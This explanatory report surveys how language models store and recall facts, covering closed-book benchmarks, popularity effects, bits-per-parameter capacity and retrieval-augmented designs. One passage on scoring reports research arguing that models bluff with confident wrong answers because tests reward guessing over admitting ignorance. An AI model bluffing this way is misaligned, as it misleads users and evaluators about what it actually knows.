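# Memorisation versus retrieval in language models: how well small and large models answer factual questions without outside text

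## What it means for a language model to answer from memory

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them factual questions, such as who wrote a book or where someone went to university. A model can answer from memory, using what it retained from training, or from a document that another program has found and given to it. Since about 2019, researchers have been measuring how well models answer from memory, and they still disagree about what the measurements mean.

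### How facts get into the parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Each one sets the strength of a connection in a large network, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) reports that GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion.

During training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Nobody enters any facts, but the model picks them up as its predictions improve. For example, grammar suggests that "Dante was born in" continues with a place or a year, but only something specific to Dante suggests Florence. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External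 Knowledge* (2025), researchers left factual values out of the prediction objective, which discourages the model from memorising them, and had it look the values up in a database.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a language model learns individual facts. They resumed the training of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. Each time the model trained on such a passage, the probability it gave the correct words jumped, then fell part of the way back over the following steps. On this account, a model retains a fact when repeated exposure raises that probability faster than forgetting lowers it, which would explain why models do badly on facts that few texts mention.

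A fluent answer of the right type is weak evidence that a model knows the fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on made-up biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces and universities are common. Progress then stalled, for longer when the biographies covered more people, before the models learned which birthplace went with which name. As they learned these facts, they also began giving confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data.

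### A fact and a passage

Here, "memorise" can mean that a model reproduces a passage word for word, or that it answers a question about what the passage states, however the question is worded. Zucchet and colleagues contrast knowing that Paris is the capital of France with remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France".

Language models can memorise text word for word. For *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) slid a window of 100 tokens along each of 200 books, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each window and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised the first Harry Potter book so thoroughly that it could reproduce nearly all of it from the opening few words. But most of the 14 models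 they tested had not memorised most of the books.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents about invented events. They note that models very often learn a fact without memorising verbatim the document that contained it. They also found that bare lists of facts improved question answering least, and that varied documents about the same events worked better. Chang and colleagues found that repeating an identical passage gave a larger immediate gain than paraphrasing it, but the gain faded faster, and the two methods ended up roughly level.

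*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) places factual recall on a continuum between recitation and reasoning, and finds that removing certain directions from a model's parameters impairs both recall and recitation. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes a memorised paragraph as spread over many trigger phrases, unlike a single fact. Answering factual questions depends on single facts, so the rest of this report deals with those.

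### One question, two routes

In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, where the novelist Ellen Litman studied, both from memory and with retrieved text.

In the first case, the model received only the question, so its answer had to come from its parameters. It answered Stanford University, which is wrong. Answering without outside text or search is called closed-book answering.

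In the second case, a search program called BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, first searched Wikipedia and returned a short biography. According to the biography, Litman was born in Moscow, emigrated to Pittsburgh in 1992 and took a degree at the University of Pittsburgh. The researchers put that passage in the prompt with the question, and the model answered University of Pittsburgh. This is retrieval, and it uses the same parameters as the first case with a different input.

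Retrieval can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When asked where George H.W. Bush studied, GPT-3.5 correctly answered Yale from its parameters. When given a retrieved passage about the Bush presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, it answered Texas A&M instead.

### The first tests

The idea of directly testing which facts a model has stored goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). The researchers took triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and turned each into a sentence with a blank. A model passed if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. The best model, BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, averaged 32.3% over 41 relations from the database Wikidata. Always giving the most common answer for each relation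 would have scored 22.0%, so a good part of BERT-large's score may not require knowing anything about the individual subject. For relations with one object per subject, such as capital cities, BERT-large scored 74.5%, compared with less than 2% for always giving the most common answer. The researchers called their results a lower bound, because a model that failed on their wording of a fact might have answered correctly with a different wording.

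A year later Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested models on ordinary questions instead of gaps to fill in. They named the task "closed-book question answering", after exams taken without notes. They trained Google's T5 models further on questions paired with answers, without any supporting documents. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz-league questions, the score rose from 29.1% at 220 million parameters to 50.1% at 11 billion. Further training on filling in names and dates blanked out of Wikipedia text raised the largest model's score to 60.5%. That was competitive with systems that searched for their answers, and it made closed-book answering look practical.

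### How a closed-book test works

Researchers commonly generate test questions from a database or have people write them. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA by drawing triples from Wikidata across 16 kinds of relation and putting them into question templates. Its 14,000 questions have subjects that range from famous to obscure. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had people write the 4,326 questions of OpenAI's SimpleQA, each with a single answer that does not change over time. A second person answered every question independently. The team kept only questions on which the two people agreed and which at least one of four OpenAI model responses had got wrong. A SimpleQA score therefore does not estimate how often a model is right about the things people usually ask.

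Mallen and colleagues used a plain prompt, the letter Q with the question and then the letter A with nothing after it. For most models they put fifteen solved examples in front, which show the format without giving away the answer. They used none for GPT-3 because the examples would have cost upwards of $3,000. Testing memory also requires turning search off. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report near-perfect scores on *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, when models may use tools, so scores obtained with search on would be very little evidence of what a model's parameters store.

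A simple way to mark a model's answers is to compare their text with a list of accepted answers. Roberts and colleagues required an exact match after removing capitals, articles and punctuation, then checked by hand 150 answers that this rule had marked wrong. Twenty were right but phrased differently ("katherine kiernan maria mulgrew" for Kate Mulgrew), another 20 were right but missing from the list, and 17 were to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article they referred to. Correcting for this raised the model's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8, a larger change than most of the differences between models that people argue about. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also warns that answer lists can omit valid answers.

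Mallen and colleagues were more lenient and accepted any response that contained a correct answer, so "Stanford or the University of Pittsburgh" would pass even if only one of the two were correct.

Newer tests use a second language model to mark responses, which is given the question, the reference answer and the response. In SimpleQA, it labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues checked 300 of its labels and disagreed with two. Haas and colleagues later tightened the instructions so that a response listing several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted, and numerical answers have an explicit tolerance. Marking with a model is clearly better than matching strings, though results marked in different ways are hard to compare.

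### What refusals and lucky guesses do to a score

Closed-book accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A refusal, such as "I don't know", counts as a wrong answer.

Suppose two models have each stored the answers to the same 40 questions out of 100. If one refuses to answer the remaining 60 and the other guesses and gets 10 of them right, the guesser scores 50% and the cautious model 40%, although both have stored the same answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models bluff partly because developers tune them to do well on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

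Wei and colleagues therefore report a second number, the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly. They combine the two numbers in an F-score, which is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), and stays low if either number is low. The table compares the invented pair with two real models from Haas and colleagues' results.

| Model | Attempted | Closed-book accuracy | Correct among attempted | F-score |
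|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (invented) | 40% | 40% | 100% | 57.1 |
| Guessing (invented) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 27.8% | 28.7% | 28.2 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is well ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on accuracy, but the two are level on F-score. Neither measure shows which model has stored more, because nobody knows what Claude would have scored on the questions it declined. Wei and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to subtract points for each wrong answer. If each wrong answer loses one point, the cautious model still scores 40 and the guesser falls to zero, but somebody has to choose the size of the penalty.

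Some questions are easier to guess than others. Mallen and colleagues found that models often give the most common answer when few are possible, such as red for a colour, or infer a person's nationality from their name. Asking the same question several times helps filter out occasional lucky guesses, but not guesses that are reliably right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) collects eight responses to every question and requires more than half of the gradable ones to be right.

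### Measuring popularity

Much of the argument depends on popularity, meaning how often people write or read about a fact or its subject. Nobody can measure this directly, so each study uses a proxy.

- Page views: Mallen and colleagues take the monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page.
- Counts of mentions: Maekawa and colleagues count how often a subject, or a subject together with a relation, turns up in triples extracted from Wikipedia.
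- Counts of training documents: Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, count the pieces of training text in which the question's subject and its answer both occur, which requires access to the training data.

Measures of popularity do not always agree, and the choice of measure can change a result. Facts that score low on any of these measures are the rare facts, which researchers often call the long tail.

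### Three views and four questions

One view is that small models already store the facts people ask about most, and that making them bigger does little for the rest, which are better looked up. A rival view is that size determines how many facts a model can store, because parameters have a limited capacity, which some researchers express in bits per parameter. On this view, larger models should store more facts, including rare ones.

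Calderon and colleagues instead call a fact stored if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it was trained on, for instance when it sees the original passage cut off just before the answer. By that test, the largest models they examined had stored 95–98% of the facts in a set drawn from Wikipedia, yet these models often failed to produce a stored fact in reply to a plain question. If this is right, large models get facts wrong mostly because they fail to recall what they have stored, and thinking, meaning text that a model generates before its answer, can partly fix this.

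These views could each be true of some models and some facts. They part company on four questions:

- Do small models really know the popular facts, or do their scores owe much to easy questions and good guesses?
- Does a larger model know more rare facts, or does extra size mostly firm up the popular ones?
- When a large model gets a fact wrong, is the fact missing from its parameters or merely out of reach?
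- When does looking a fact up beat remembering it, given that a search can return the wrong page?

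## The view that small models already know the popular facts

If a model retains only the facts that its training text repeats often enough, even a small model should learn the facts that people write about most, and a bigger model should mostly add the next most common ones. Most of the remaining facts appear in only a handful of texts, so no model of practical size will learn many of them, but a search program can find such a fact from one good page.

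Most of the evidence comes from three sets of questions, PopQA, WiTQA and Head-to-Tail, whose makers varied popularity on purpose.

### PopQA

Earlier question sets mostly covered well-known subjects, so researchers could not use them to tell whether a larger model knew more facts in general or only more of the famous ones. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA to find out. A typical question follows the template "Who was the director of [subject]?", and any object that Wikidata links to the subject by that relation counts as correct, so a question about a film with two directors has two right answers.

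Sampling evenly would have filled PopQA with obscure subjects. To include enough famous ones, the team drew a random number R between 0 and 1 for each triple and kept the triple only if f > exp(8R − 6), where f is how often the subject's names occur in an 800-megabyte sample of web text. If f is a simple count, a triple is kept three times out of four when its subject occurs once, always when it occurs at least eight times, and never when it doesn't occur. So PopQA probably leaves out the most obscure subjects, and models may do worse on those than the figures below suggest.

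The team put the 14,282 questions to ten models: four sizes of Meta's OPT (1.3 to 13 billion parameters), four of GPT-Neo from the research group EleutherAI (1.3 to 20 billion), and two versions of GPT-3. GPT-Neo 20B answered 25% correctly from memory and GPT-3 answered 35%. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo 6B scored 15%, GPT-Neo 20B 16% and davinci-003, the newer GPT-3, 19%. From these figures, GPT-3's lead over GPT-Neo 20B works out at about 3 points on those 4,000 questions and about 13 points on the other 10,000 or so.

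Accuracy rose with model size on questions about subjects whose pages got more than around 10,000 views a month, but stayed nearly flat for less-viewed subjects. The same thing happened on EntityQuestions, an older question set that also covers many obscure subjects.

Mallen and colleagues concluded that a fact must reach a rough threshold of popularity before a model reliably memorises it, and that the threshold is lower for larger models. But obscure subjects vastly outnumber famous ones, so even a large drop in the threshold brings in only a small share of the obscure ones. The team did not expect models of any practical size to memorise much about these subjects. They suspected that earlier results favouring larger models, including those of Roberts and colleagues, came from question sets full of popular subjects. They also noted that popularity is practical to use because a system can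 estimate it from the question alone, before the model answers.

The evidence that larger models do no better on rare subjects is weaker than it looks. GPT-3 was not given the solved examples that the other models saw, which may have lowered its score. Part of every model's accuracy of about 15% probably comes from lucky guesses on questions about countries, sports and colours, and this could hide small gains in what the models have stored.

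PopQA also gives little support to the claim that small models know the popular facts. The correlation between a subject's popularity (on a logarithmic scale) and a correct answer was about 0.4 for davinci-003 but only about 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, so popularity barely improved the smallest model's answers. The evidence for the claim about small models comes from WiTQA.

### WiTQA

Maekawa and colleagues thought the fame of the subject was too crude a measure, because some facts about famous people are little known. By their counts, George H.W. Bush is at about the 90th percentile of subjects, but Bush paired with the relation "educated at" is only at the 42nd.

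To count facts, the researchers matched names in the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles to Wikidata and listed every triple whose subject and object occurred in the same summary. They then counted how often each subject appeared with each relation. For example, every summary that mentions both Chicago and the United States adds one to the count for Chicago with "country". They sampled up to 200 triples for each of 32 relations in each of seven frequency bands, from fewer than five mentions to 1,000 or more, which gave 14,837 questions. By this measure, PopQA is mostly obscure, since 65% of its questions concern subject-relation pairs that never occurred in the summaries.

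Templates can produce odd questions such as "What sport does the 2008-09 Maltese Premier League play?", so the team had GPT-3.5 write the questions. GPT-3.5 then tried to answer each one from a passage that contained the answer, and rewrote those it failed to answer. After three rounds, 95% of the questions passed, and people rewrote the other 743.

The test covered ten models, from Google's Flan-T5-small, with 60 million parameters, to GPT-4. Each got the question and an instruction to give only the answer. Flan-T5-large, with 770 million parameters, scored up to 80% on questions whose subject and relation occurred together more than 1,000 times. The chart's caption reads, "Even small models memorize factual knowledge about popular questions." Some of that 80% may come from easy questions, but it is a high score for a model with less than 1/200 of GPT-3's parameters.

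On less popular questions, the small models fell well behind the medium and large ones. This supports looking up rare facts if the model is small, but it seems at odds with PopQA's flat line, because here size did help on all but the most popular questions. The choice of popularity measure may account for some of the difference. When Maekawa and colleagues sorted their own questions by page views, accuracy did not rise steadily with popularity, but it did when they sorted by their counts.

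They also split the questions at the median of two counts: how often the subject occurs at all (12), and how often it occurs with the relation in question (5). The GPT models scored over 80% when both counts were above the median, but struggled when both were low. For little-known subjects with common relations, Llama 2 and the GPT models recalled the answer about as often as the search program BM25 found a passage containing it, or more often. An example is a place that Wikipedia's summaries rarely mention, but nearly always together with its country. The models may have inferred some of these answers from the subject's name. Even so, the result suggests that a system deciding whether to search should consider how often the subject appears with the relation in question, as well as how well known the subject is.

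### Head-to-Tail

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models on 18,171 questions about films, books, academic life and general knowledge. They ranked the subjects in each area by popularity, using figures such as votes on the film site IMDb or, where there were none, the number of recorded facts. The "head" is the most popular subjects, which together hold a third of the total popularity. The "torso" holds the next third and the "tail" the last. On IMDb, the head has 767 titles and the tail about 7.5 million.

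Each template produced equal numbers of questions about the three groups. The team told the models to keep answers short and to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. ChatGPT marked the answers, and the team checked 840 of these marks by hand and agreed with 98%. The table gives closed-book accuracy for GPT-4 and for the four sizes of LLaMA, a model family from Meta.

| Model | Head | Torso | Tail |
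|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 19.0% | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| LLaMA 13B | 22.0% | 14.8% | 6.3% |
| LLaMA 33B | 26.0% | 19.8% | 8.8% |
| LLaMA 65B | 25.9% | 18.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |

Accuracy fell from head to tail for every model, which supports the part of the view about popularity. There is also some support for the part about size. LLaMA 65B did no better than LLaMA 33B, although both had the same training data. Sun and colleagues took this as a sign that, past a certain size, the amount of text about a fact matters more than the number of parameters, but one pair of models is limited evidence for that. From 7B to 33B, accuracy on the tail rose by only 3.4 points, but that was an increase of more than half, a larger proportional gain than on the head. GPT-4 is also hard to compare with these models because it declined to answer about half of the questions, whereas LLaMA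 65B declined almost none. Its lead in stored facts is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

The Head-to-Tail results do not suggest that small models know the popular facts. LLaMA 7B got 19% on the head questions, and even GPT-4 got only 46% on the most popular tenth of them. WiTQA offers a way to reconcile these scores with the view that small models do know popular facts. Head-to-Tail picks famous subjects for its head questions and then asks about many kinds of attributes, using 423 templates, so many of these questions may concern little-known facts about well-known subjects.

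Sun and colleagues also tested whether the popularity of the relation alone made a difference, and found no consistent pattern. This doesn't contradict WiTQA, which counts each relation together with its subject. Sun and colleagues recommended storing popular facts both in the model and in a database of triples, and keeping the rest mainly as triples that a system fetches when needed.

### Newer small models

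All the models in these three studies date from 2023 or earlier. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives closed-book scores for Hugging Face's more recent SmolLM2 family of small models on PopQA, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA Verified.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 14.7 | 18.9 | 1.3 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 25.4 | 22.7 | 1.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 45.1 | 24.0 | 2.1 |

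The largest of the three has about thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on more than five times as much text. Its TriviaQA score is three times as high, but its PopQA score is only five points higher. This is roughly the pattern the threshold account predicts, on a much smaller scale than in 2022. Better training has evidently made up for a good deal of the difference in size, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model comes within a point of GPT-Neo 20B's earlier PopQA score, although the two teams may have prompted and marked their models differently.

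Popularity still matters in larger models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 38 models on scholarly references and reports that recall follows an S-shaped curve in a combination of the logarithm of the parameter count and how well the training data covers the topic. The fitted curve predicts that larger models recall more of the rarely cited work, which implies a larger role for model size than PopQA did.

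### The argument in 2025 and 2026

People who now argue for small models with search usually object to what large models use their parameters for, and rarely base their argument on how much small models know.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, argued that training a model on internet text gives it both knowledge and intelligence, and that the two can be separated. Much of the text is junk, he said, so developers need very large models to compress it, and most of that compression is "memory work instead of cognitive work". He also thinks that models rely on their knowledge in a way that makes them do badly when a task departs from what is on the internet. He wants a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters that keeps the methods of reasoning and looks up most facts. It would still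 keep a basic curriculum of knowledge, because if it looked up everything, he said, "you can't think in your head". Keeping this basic knowledge and dropping the esoteric part is close to the older proposal about popular and rare facts.

A simpler reason is that a small model given a short summary from a search would need far less computation. Goedecke points out in a 2025 blog post, *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, that a model multiplies through all its parameters for every token, including those that store the plot of an anime series when the question is about someone's email. A phone cannot hold a large model in fast memory, and by his rough estimate it would take about 30 seconds per token to run one.

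Apple's system, described by Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), keeps a small model permanently loaded and adds a block of extra parameters, chosen from a bank to suit the question. It fetches parameters instead of text, but it divides the work in the same way, with common knowledge in the small model and rare knowledge in the bank. One of the researchers' reasons for this design is that in an ordinary model every document adjusts the same parameters, so adjustments from unrelated documents tend to wipe out a rarely mentioned fact. In Apple's system, a block changes only when the model trains on documents about similar topics.

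One test used the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right for the fifth of the elements that its training data mentions least. Adding a fetched block of parameters, about 10% of the model's size, raised this to 83%. The gains were smaller on a broader group of knowledge tests, where a 160-million-parameter model improved from 34.1% to 40.3%.

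In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) at Cornell University went further and tried to keep specific facts out of the parameters altogether. They argued that a model must see a fact many times to remember it, and that learning to look facts up is easier. A database is also easier to check and correct. In their view, the model should hold general knowledge, such as that Napoleon had a mother and a birthplace, while the date and town of his birth belong in the database, however famous they are. Their 382-million-parameter model scored 31.9 for the accuracy of the biographies it wrote, against 34.0 for Llama 2 7B, which is about eighteen times larger.

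Before training starts on the successor, Co-LMLM, another program marks the factual phrases in the training text and writes a question for each. During training, the model learns to signal that a fact comes next, but is not trained to predict the fact itself. It also learns to make its internal state at that point resemble its internal state after reading the matching question. When the model later gives the signal while writing an answer, a search program uses that internal state as a query, finds the closest match among up to 2.2 billion stored phrases and inserts it into the text. The model then continues writing.

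This 360-million-parameter model scored 50.6% on PopQA. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 18.9%. With its lookups switched off, the new model scored 17.3%, so nearly all of the gain came from the stored phrases. With lookups on, it scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models answered from memory, while the new model could search an index of billions of phrases, so the comparison measures how much the index helps. Most of the new model's PopQA errors came from fetching the wrong phrase.

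There is also a theoretical argument. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorise, and proves that a model with an external tool has no such limit. A version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*. *KARLA* (2026), which connects a model to a database that its user already has, relies on a similar limit of about 2 bits per parameter, or about 250 megabytes per billion parameters. These results are consistent with the view that size determines how much a model knows. The disagreement is over whether the extra parameters are worth having.

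Whether a model can reason well without broad knowledge is less settled. The strongest evidence in these sources that it can comes from *HRM-Text* (2026), a compact model that does well on mathematics tests without the trillions of tokens of training text that usually provide that knowledge. The model doesn't yet look anything up, but the paper proposes this as a next step. Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be separated very far from knowledge. People learn to reason from concrete examples, and a model that loses the examples may also lose the technique.

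A small model must also detect when it needs to search. Karpathy's imagined core "knows that it doesn't know". *Evolve* (2026), a system that pairs a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with an outside store of facts, rejects that design, arguing that small models can't reliably assess what they know. It sends factual questions to the store without first having the model try to answer from memory, so it makes little use of any popular facts the model has memorised.

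## The view that a model's size sets how much it knows

The systems described at the end of the last section put facts in a database because a model's parameters have limited room. People who think that size determines knowledge conclude from the same limit that a model with more parameters will know more. They support this with theory about how much room a fact takes up and with comparisons of real models.

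### How much room a fact takes up

A model can calculate the product of 17 and 23 without having stored the answer, but it can't derive the year a provincial museum opened from the other facts it has stored. If that year isn't in its parameters, the model has to guess.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that storing such a year takes about 9 bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the plausible years run from 1500 to 2025, there are roughly 500 candidates. A question such as "Was it before 1760?" halves the list, and about nine halvings leave a single year, since 2⁹ is 512. In general, singling out one of n equally likely answers takes log₂ n bits. Facts that a model can partly guess take fewer bits. If the museum has a Portuguese name, its country is probably Portugal or Brazil, and one bit is nearly enough to identify it.

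The parameters limit how many bits a model can hold. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number can take at most 2¹⁶ values, so a model with P of them has at most 2¹⁶ᴾ possible states. Suppose the world could contain more different sets of facts than that. Then at least two of these sets would have to leave the model in the same state, and its answers would be wrong for one of them. No training method can get past this ceiling of 16 bits per parameter, and real training may stop well short of it. Whatever the achievable figure is, the sum has the same form:

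parameters needed ≥ (number of facts × bits per fact) ÷ bits per parameter

### Measuring bits per parameter

Because nobody can count the facts on the internet, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used biographies of invented people in *Physics of Language Models*. A program randomly chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer and wrote them into a short biography. Because the choices were random, the researchers could calculate how much information each biography contained. A birth date accounted for about 16 bits, a university chosen from 300 for about 8, and the whole biography for 47.6, plus a few more for the name. The city where the person worked added no information because it was always the city of the employer's headquarters.

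They trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies of up to 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times, usually in a different wording. They used the probability each model gave to the correct details to calculate the fewest bits its parameters must contain. A model that is certain of every correct detail gets credit for all 47.6 bits, and one that guesses blindly gets none. A model that has narrowed 300 universities down to two gets about 7 of the 8 bits.

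The fullest models held just over 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. Changing the models' depth or width, or the number of details per person, made little difference. Rounding the finished parameters from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Most of this knowledge was also usable. After further training on questions and answers about half of the people, the models could answer questions about the other half, with a noticeable loss only in models filled to the limit.

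Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by training models on random tokens instead of language. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 per sequence. Random sequences have no patterns, so a model can only predict them better than chance by memorising them. The researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger collections of these sequences. The models memorised small collections completely, but beyond a certain size the total number of bits they retained stopped rising, at about 3.6 per parameter. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

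The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter is probably due to the different tasks, since a model trained on biographies must also learn some English and connect a name with its details in sentences it hasn't seen before. Both figures come from models far smaller than the ones people use. The figure for random tokens is a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

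Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary web text. The models at first memorised individual passages, but once the text held more information than they had room for, they retained less about each passage and began to do better on text they had never seen. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model that can't store every passage separately has to save room by storing what the passages share. Commercial models are trained on far more text than they have room to store. The researchers' example is a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. In such a model, a fact that occurs in one document competes for room with patterns that help to predict millions of documents.

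### The sum for a billion parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits, or about 220 million facts at 9 bits each. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 400 million facts. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together. That comparison relies on their guess that the roughly 20 billion words in those sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

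Real models fall far short of this. LLaMA 7B, which is the same size as the model in that example, answered only 19% of the Head-to-Tail questions about the most popular subjects. The biography experiments suggest two reasons. One is that they repeated each fact 1,000 times. With 100 repetitions, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and many real facts come up far fewer than 100 times.

The other reason is that what a model of a given size retains depends heavily on the rest of its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with junk biographies of another 100 million invented people, who each appeared too rarely for a model to learn anything about them. With seven tokens of junk for every useful one, and 100 repetitions of each useful fact, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. For a billion parameters, that would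 leave room for about 5 or 6 million facts of 9 bits, compared with 220 million. Repeating the useful facts more often recovered most of the loss, and junk that repeated the same few facts caused none. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a web page might begin with its site's name, cut the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, did the same kind of experiment with real facts, taken mostly from a table of 10 million Chinese companies. They trained models of up to 500 million parameters on facts such as a company's founding date or legal representative, using one fixed sentence pattern for each kind of fact. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them exactly. Capacity rose linearly with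 the number of parameters, and a line fitted to the small models correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger.

They then repeated the experiment with Wikidata, which holds about 15 billion triples. By their estimate, memorising all of them would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. That is about 67 parameters per triple, which could hold over 130 bits at 2 bits per parameter, although some triples, such as those containing long names, take much more than 9 bits to store. The estimate extrapolates to a model thousands of times larger than any the team trained. It also assumes far more repetition than usual, since developers generally pass through their training text about once. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models memorised almost nothing accurately.

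Their other experiments help to explain why models use their room so poorly:

- Learning a fact in both directions, from company to registration number and from registration number to company, took as much room as learning two unrelated facts.
- Learning the longitudes of two companies did not make it any cheaper to learn the difference between them. Closely related details of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, did share room.
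- Training the model to classify product reviews at the same time reduced the number of facts it memorised.
- Later facts overwrote earlier ones. A model that learned companies' longitudes and then the authors of books kept none of the longitudes.

Larger models can store more facts, but models store so much less than they could that a well-trained small model could know more than a badly trained large one. Size would set how much models know in practice only if developers trained them similarly enough that each used a similar share of its capacity. Only a comparison of real models can show whether this happens.

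### The Incompressible Knowledge Probes

The largest such comparison is by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI (not the Li of the biography experiments). It uses 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from the capital of Norway to the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill. Of these, 557 come from Wikidata and 345 ask what a particular computer scientist works on. GPT-5 wrote another 401, which are mostly easy because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. The questions about computer scientists make up 43% of the three hardest tiers, so those tiers cover a rather narrow range of rare facts. These questions also ask for a paper, system, institution or colleague connected with the person, to stop models from getting by with a guess at a likely-sounding field.

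Li sorted the questions into seven tiers by testing them on six models. Five range from 500 million to about 1 trillion parameters, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is unknown. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly. A model's overall score is the average of its accuracy in the seven tiers. In the revised version of the study, wrong answers and refusals both score zero.

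Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, meaning models whose developers publish the parameters, so that anyone can count them. They run from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With N for the number of parameters in billions, the published slope and intercept give

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

| Parameters | Accuracy on the fitted line |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.2% |
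| 10 billion | 40.1% |
| 100 billion | 56.0% |
| 1 trillion | 71.9% |

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in the models' scores (R² = 0.91).

A model's capacity for facts grows in proportion to its size, but its score grows only with the logarithm of its size. Li attributes this to the enormous number of rare facts. Each step toward rarer facts takes many times more capacity but has about the same weight in the test. As in WiTQA, the important factor is how often texts mention the particular fact. Across the models, recognition averaged 73% for the names of prominent institutions and places, but only 47% for their founding years.

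The line is an average, and some models fall far enough from it to show that size is not all that matters. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from its score, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% were within a factor of three. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but was estimated at about 18 billion, while Nvidia's Nemotron has 70 billion and was estimated at 490 billion.

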